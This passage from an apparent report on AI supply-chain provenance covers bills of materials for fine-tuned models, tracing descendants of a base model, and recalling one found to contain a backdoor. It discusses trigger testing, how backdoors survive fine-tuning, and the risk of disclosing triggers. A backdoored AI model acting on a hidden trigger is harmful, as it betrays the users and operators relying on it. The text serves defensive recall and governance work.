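| Tests | 440 harmful requests: 84% refused before training, 85% after. 1,000 past tickets: 91% handled correctly |
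| Licence | Llama 3.1 Community License for the model, internal use only for the dataset |

The hashes matter most in a recall, because one model name can cover several versions. The shop can use the dataset and training settings to rebuild the model on another base, then compare the replacement's test scores with the recorded ones.

Two open formats are in common use. In CycloneDX, a developer lists the base model under the fine-tuned model's "ancestors" and describes each dataset as a separate component. The format's list of model parameters includes standard terms for the tuning method, such as LoRA and QLoRA. The ancestor in CycloneDX's own example has a name and a version number but no hash, so anyone who copies the example should add one. SPDX, the Linux Foundation's format, has had separate profiles for AI models and datasets since version 3.0, released in April 2024. According to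 *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the AI profile covers training configuration, resource usage, evaluation results and known risks.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) warns that the two formats are sometimes incompatible. Some tools avoid this problem by exporting the same record in either format, as JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes. For a small team, filling in the fields matters much more than which format it chooses.

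The most detailed official guidance comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which listed 50 recommended elements in May. They include model and dataset hashes, licences, the origin of the data and a link to known vulnerabilities. The group suggests naming a fine-tuned model's predecessor in the model's general description. A company should also list the predecessor as a dependency, because software can't reliably search a free-text description.

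None of the 50 elements is mandatory. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) argues that an optional list can't serve as a minimum, and that entries such as "security controls" are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. It also argues that an AI bill of materials has to include, or come with, a full list of the system's ordinary software. For that list, companies can follow CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which American and partner agencies published in July. It applies to all software, though the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) notes that AI systems may need more elements.

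### How many organisations keep such records

There seems to be no reliable count of organisations that keep AI bills of materials. *AIBoMGen* describes adoption as limited and attributes this to low awareness and immature tools. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep such records internally.

Surveys on related questions are inconsistent. In DigiCert's *AI Trust Outlook*, 53% of respondents said they could fully trace AI decisions back to the models and source data. But Backslash Security's *2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026), which summarises answers from 536 practitioners, reports that 63% can't see where AI is running. A company that doesn't know where its AI is running can hardly trace all the AI's decisions, so some of DigiCert's respondents were probably too optimistic. Both companies sell security products, and neither figure measures the use of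 bills of materials.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an open-source tool to generate AI bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. Every record had all the fields the format requires, but the fields specific to AI, such as limitations and safety risks, often lacked detail or were missing because the tool could only collect what the publishers had written. A record can therefore pass a format check and still be almost useless in a recall. A customer who asks a supplier for a bill of materials should say which fields must be filled in.

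### Finding every descendant

Suppose researchers show that one version of a popular base model has a backdoor and publish the hashes of its weight files. The shop searches its records for those hashes. It has to check the models it fine-tuned itself, as well as any merged models that include the base, quantized copies of the base, and models trained partly on data the base generated.

For models that other people made, the shop depends on those people to declare the parent models, and missing declarations compound over generations. At the rate in Chen and colleagues' sample, and if the gaps were independent, someone following declared links from the base model would find 68.5% of its children, 47% of its grandchildren and 32% of its great-grandchildren. Comparing weights can identify some of the missing descendants, but someone must first choose which models to compare.

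Publishers also break the links between models when they delete base models. During 17 weeks in 2025, they deleted an average of 127 base models a week from Hugging Face. Each week, these deletions disrupted 1,440 chains of descent and left 528 downstream models that could no longer be traced to their origins. At that rate, about 27,000 models a year would become untraceable.

Deleting a compromised base model's page would make the recall harder for the same reason. A hub could instead block downloads and keep the page, with the hashes, the known descendants and a warning.

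Users may not notice a repaired version either. Hugging Face has a field where publishers can link a model to its successor, but only 1,899 repositories, or 0.1%, use it. Many models have no successor, so that percentage overstates how often publishers neglect to add a link. Chen and colleagues also found that 145,445 models had received a substantive update after release, and a user would usually have had to read the commit history to find out.

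### Withdrawing, repairing or rebuilding

The shop should first switch off whatever could do the most damage. An agent that can issue refunds should stop at once, while a model that only sorts tickets might keep running for a few days with someone checking its output.

If the researchers have published the trigger, the shop can test each descendant with it. If 300 triggered prompts produce no hidden behaviour, the shop can conclude with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below about 1%. That may be good enough for the ticket sorter but isn't for the refund agent, because an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. If nobody knows the trigger, the shop should treat every descendant as compromised, since ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor.

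Repairing a model makes sense when the fault is outside its weights. The shop can replace a malicious chat template or loading code and keep the model, though it must also replace any passwords or keys the code could have read. If the weights contain a backdoor, it is usually better to fine-tune a different base model. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens costs little, so most of the work is testing the new model and adjusting the product to it.

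The old adapter won't help, because it only corrects one particular set of weights. The shop needs the original dataset and settings to train a new one. It should remove any examples that the compromised model generated, and preferably choose a base from a different maker, since two models from the same maker may share the poisoned data. A company that can't tolerate a long interruption can prepare by fine-tuning and testing a second base in advance.

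### What a vulnerability database for models would need

For software, public databases record known flaws. The entry for CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in Hugging Face's transformers library, identifies the package, the affected versions and the release that fixes the flaw. A company's tools can automatically compare this information with the packages it has installed. The system is imperfect, and this entry was late and overbroad, but the databases give everyone the same identifier for a flaw and the same instruction for fixing it.

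Chen and colleagues propose a similar database for models, with severity ratings, known descendants and automatic alerts. To be as useful as the software databases, it would need at least:

- **An identifier based on hashes.** People rename, copy and re-upload models, so a name and version number aren't enough.
- **The type of each descent.** An exact format conversion should keep the whole fault, while a fine-tune may have weakened it. Hugging Face has no category for conversions, and Chen and colleagues found one that its publisher had labelled as a fine-tune.
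- **A repeatable test with a measured rate.** A software version either contains the faulty code or doesn't. A descendant might show the hidden behaviour 7% of the time, so the entry should give the prompts, the settings and the number of attempts.
- **A status for every descendant.** "Affected", "tested and not affected" and "not tested" call for different responses.

Publishing a trigger also gives it to attackers. Researchers who find a software flaw often tell the maintainers privately and wait for a fix before publishing. With a model, they would have to warn the owners of all the models derived from it, which nobody can fully list, and each owner would need time to rebuild. A database could publish the hashes and severity first and share the trigger only with verified owners, but small developers might then be unable to test their own models.

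### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model to draw up technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. As a rough guide, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Training Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, which is above that threshold.

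In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) said that someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the shop,

threshold = 7.2 × 10²³ ÷ 3 = 2.4 × 10²³ operations

share of the threshold used = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (2.4 × 10²³) = 0.000002

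The threshold is 500,000 times the compute the shop used, so the shop would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach it. If the shop didn't know the base model's original compute and couldn't estimate it, the threshold would be a third of 10²³ operations, still about 69,000 times what the shop used. For base models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the substitute threshold is a third of 10²⁵.

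A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the new data, unless the base model has systemic risk. In that case, the heavier duties for such models also apply. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently cross the threshold.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's safety. A few training examples can undo a model's safeguards, and a merge may use no training compute. The European Commission calls its one-third test indicative, which leaves room to judge an unusual case by its effects. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the test as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider, and a developer would reasonably rely on that. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

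### What is in force in December 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent those requests on 24 August and has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other people's models.

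Models on the EU market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Makers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't have to produce the technical documentation or inform companies that build on their models. A model doesn't qualify for this exemption if its licence restricts use above a certain number of users. Meta's licence has such a limit, so its Llama models presumably aren't exempt.

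The shop may still have duties as the provider of an AI *system*, however much compute it used for training. The strictest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, and include documenting the system's software components, training data and tests. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these high-risk duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, they now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The Act doesn't require an AI bill of materials, but a company that keeps one will already have much of the information needed for the documentation.

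Other jurisdictions use different criteria. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. The shop's model took less than a hundredth of that in total. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in effect since August 2023, have no compute threshold. They require companies offering these services to the public to use base models and data from lawful sources, and hold those companies responsible for the content. A Chinese shop with a public chatbot would therefore have duties no matter how little it had trained the model.

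### Dividing the duties

Only base-model makers know what went into pretraining, and one correction by them can help thousands of descendants. That is a good reason to require them to publish signed versions, describe their data and announce faults. The main objection is that they can't foresee or control what others do with public weights. If they were liable for every descendant, some would stop releasing weights. The Commission partly accepts this objection. It makes those who make large changes to a model responsible, on the grounds that the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee the new risks.

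A hub, unlike any single model maker, can change the rules for every upload at once. Chen and colleagues suggest that Hugging Face require a checksum of the base model whenever someone updates a derived one. The hub could also warn the owners of all known descendants of a faulty model. It can't establish that every model is safe, because it received about 27,000 new ones a week in 2025. Strict liability could also drive publishers to sites with fewer checks. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider is the developer who uploads a model, not the hub.

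Developers who adapt a model choose the fine-tuning data, the tools and the users, so only they can test the finished product in its real setting. But they can't inspect the pretraining, and many are small companies or hobbyists. Holding them responsible for a well-hidden backdoor would punish them for missing something that specialists with access to the weights might also miss.

Responsibility is most fairly divided according to what each party can do. Makers should be responsible for what they put into the base model and for warning people about it, hubs for keeping the links between models intact and passing warnings on, and adapters for testing, recording and withdrawing their own products. EU law is weakest on warnings, because the AI Act's remaining duties for providers of exempt open models cover copyright and a summary of the training data, and neither requires the maker to tell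 anyone about a newly discovered backdoor.
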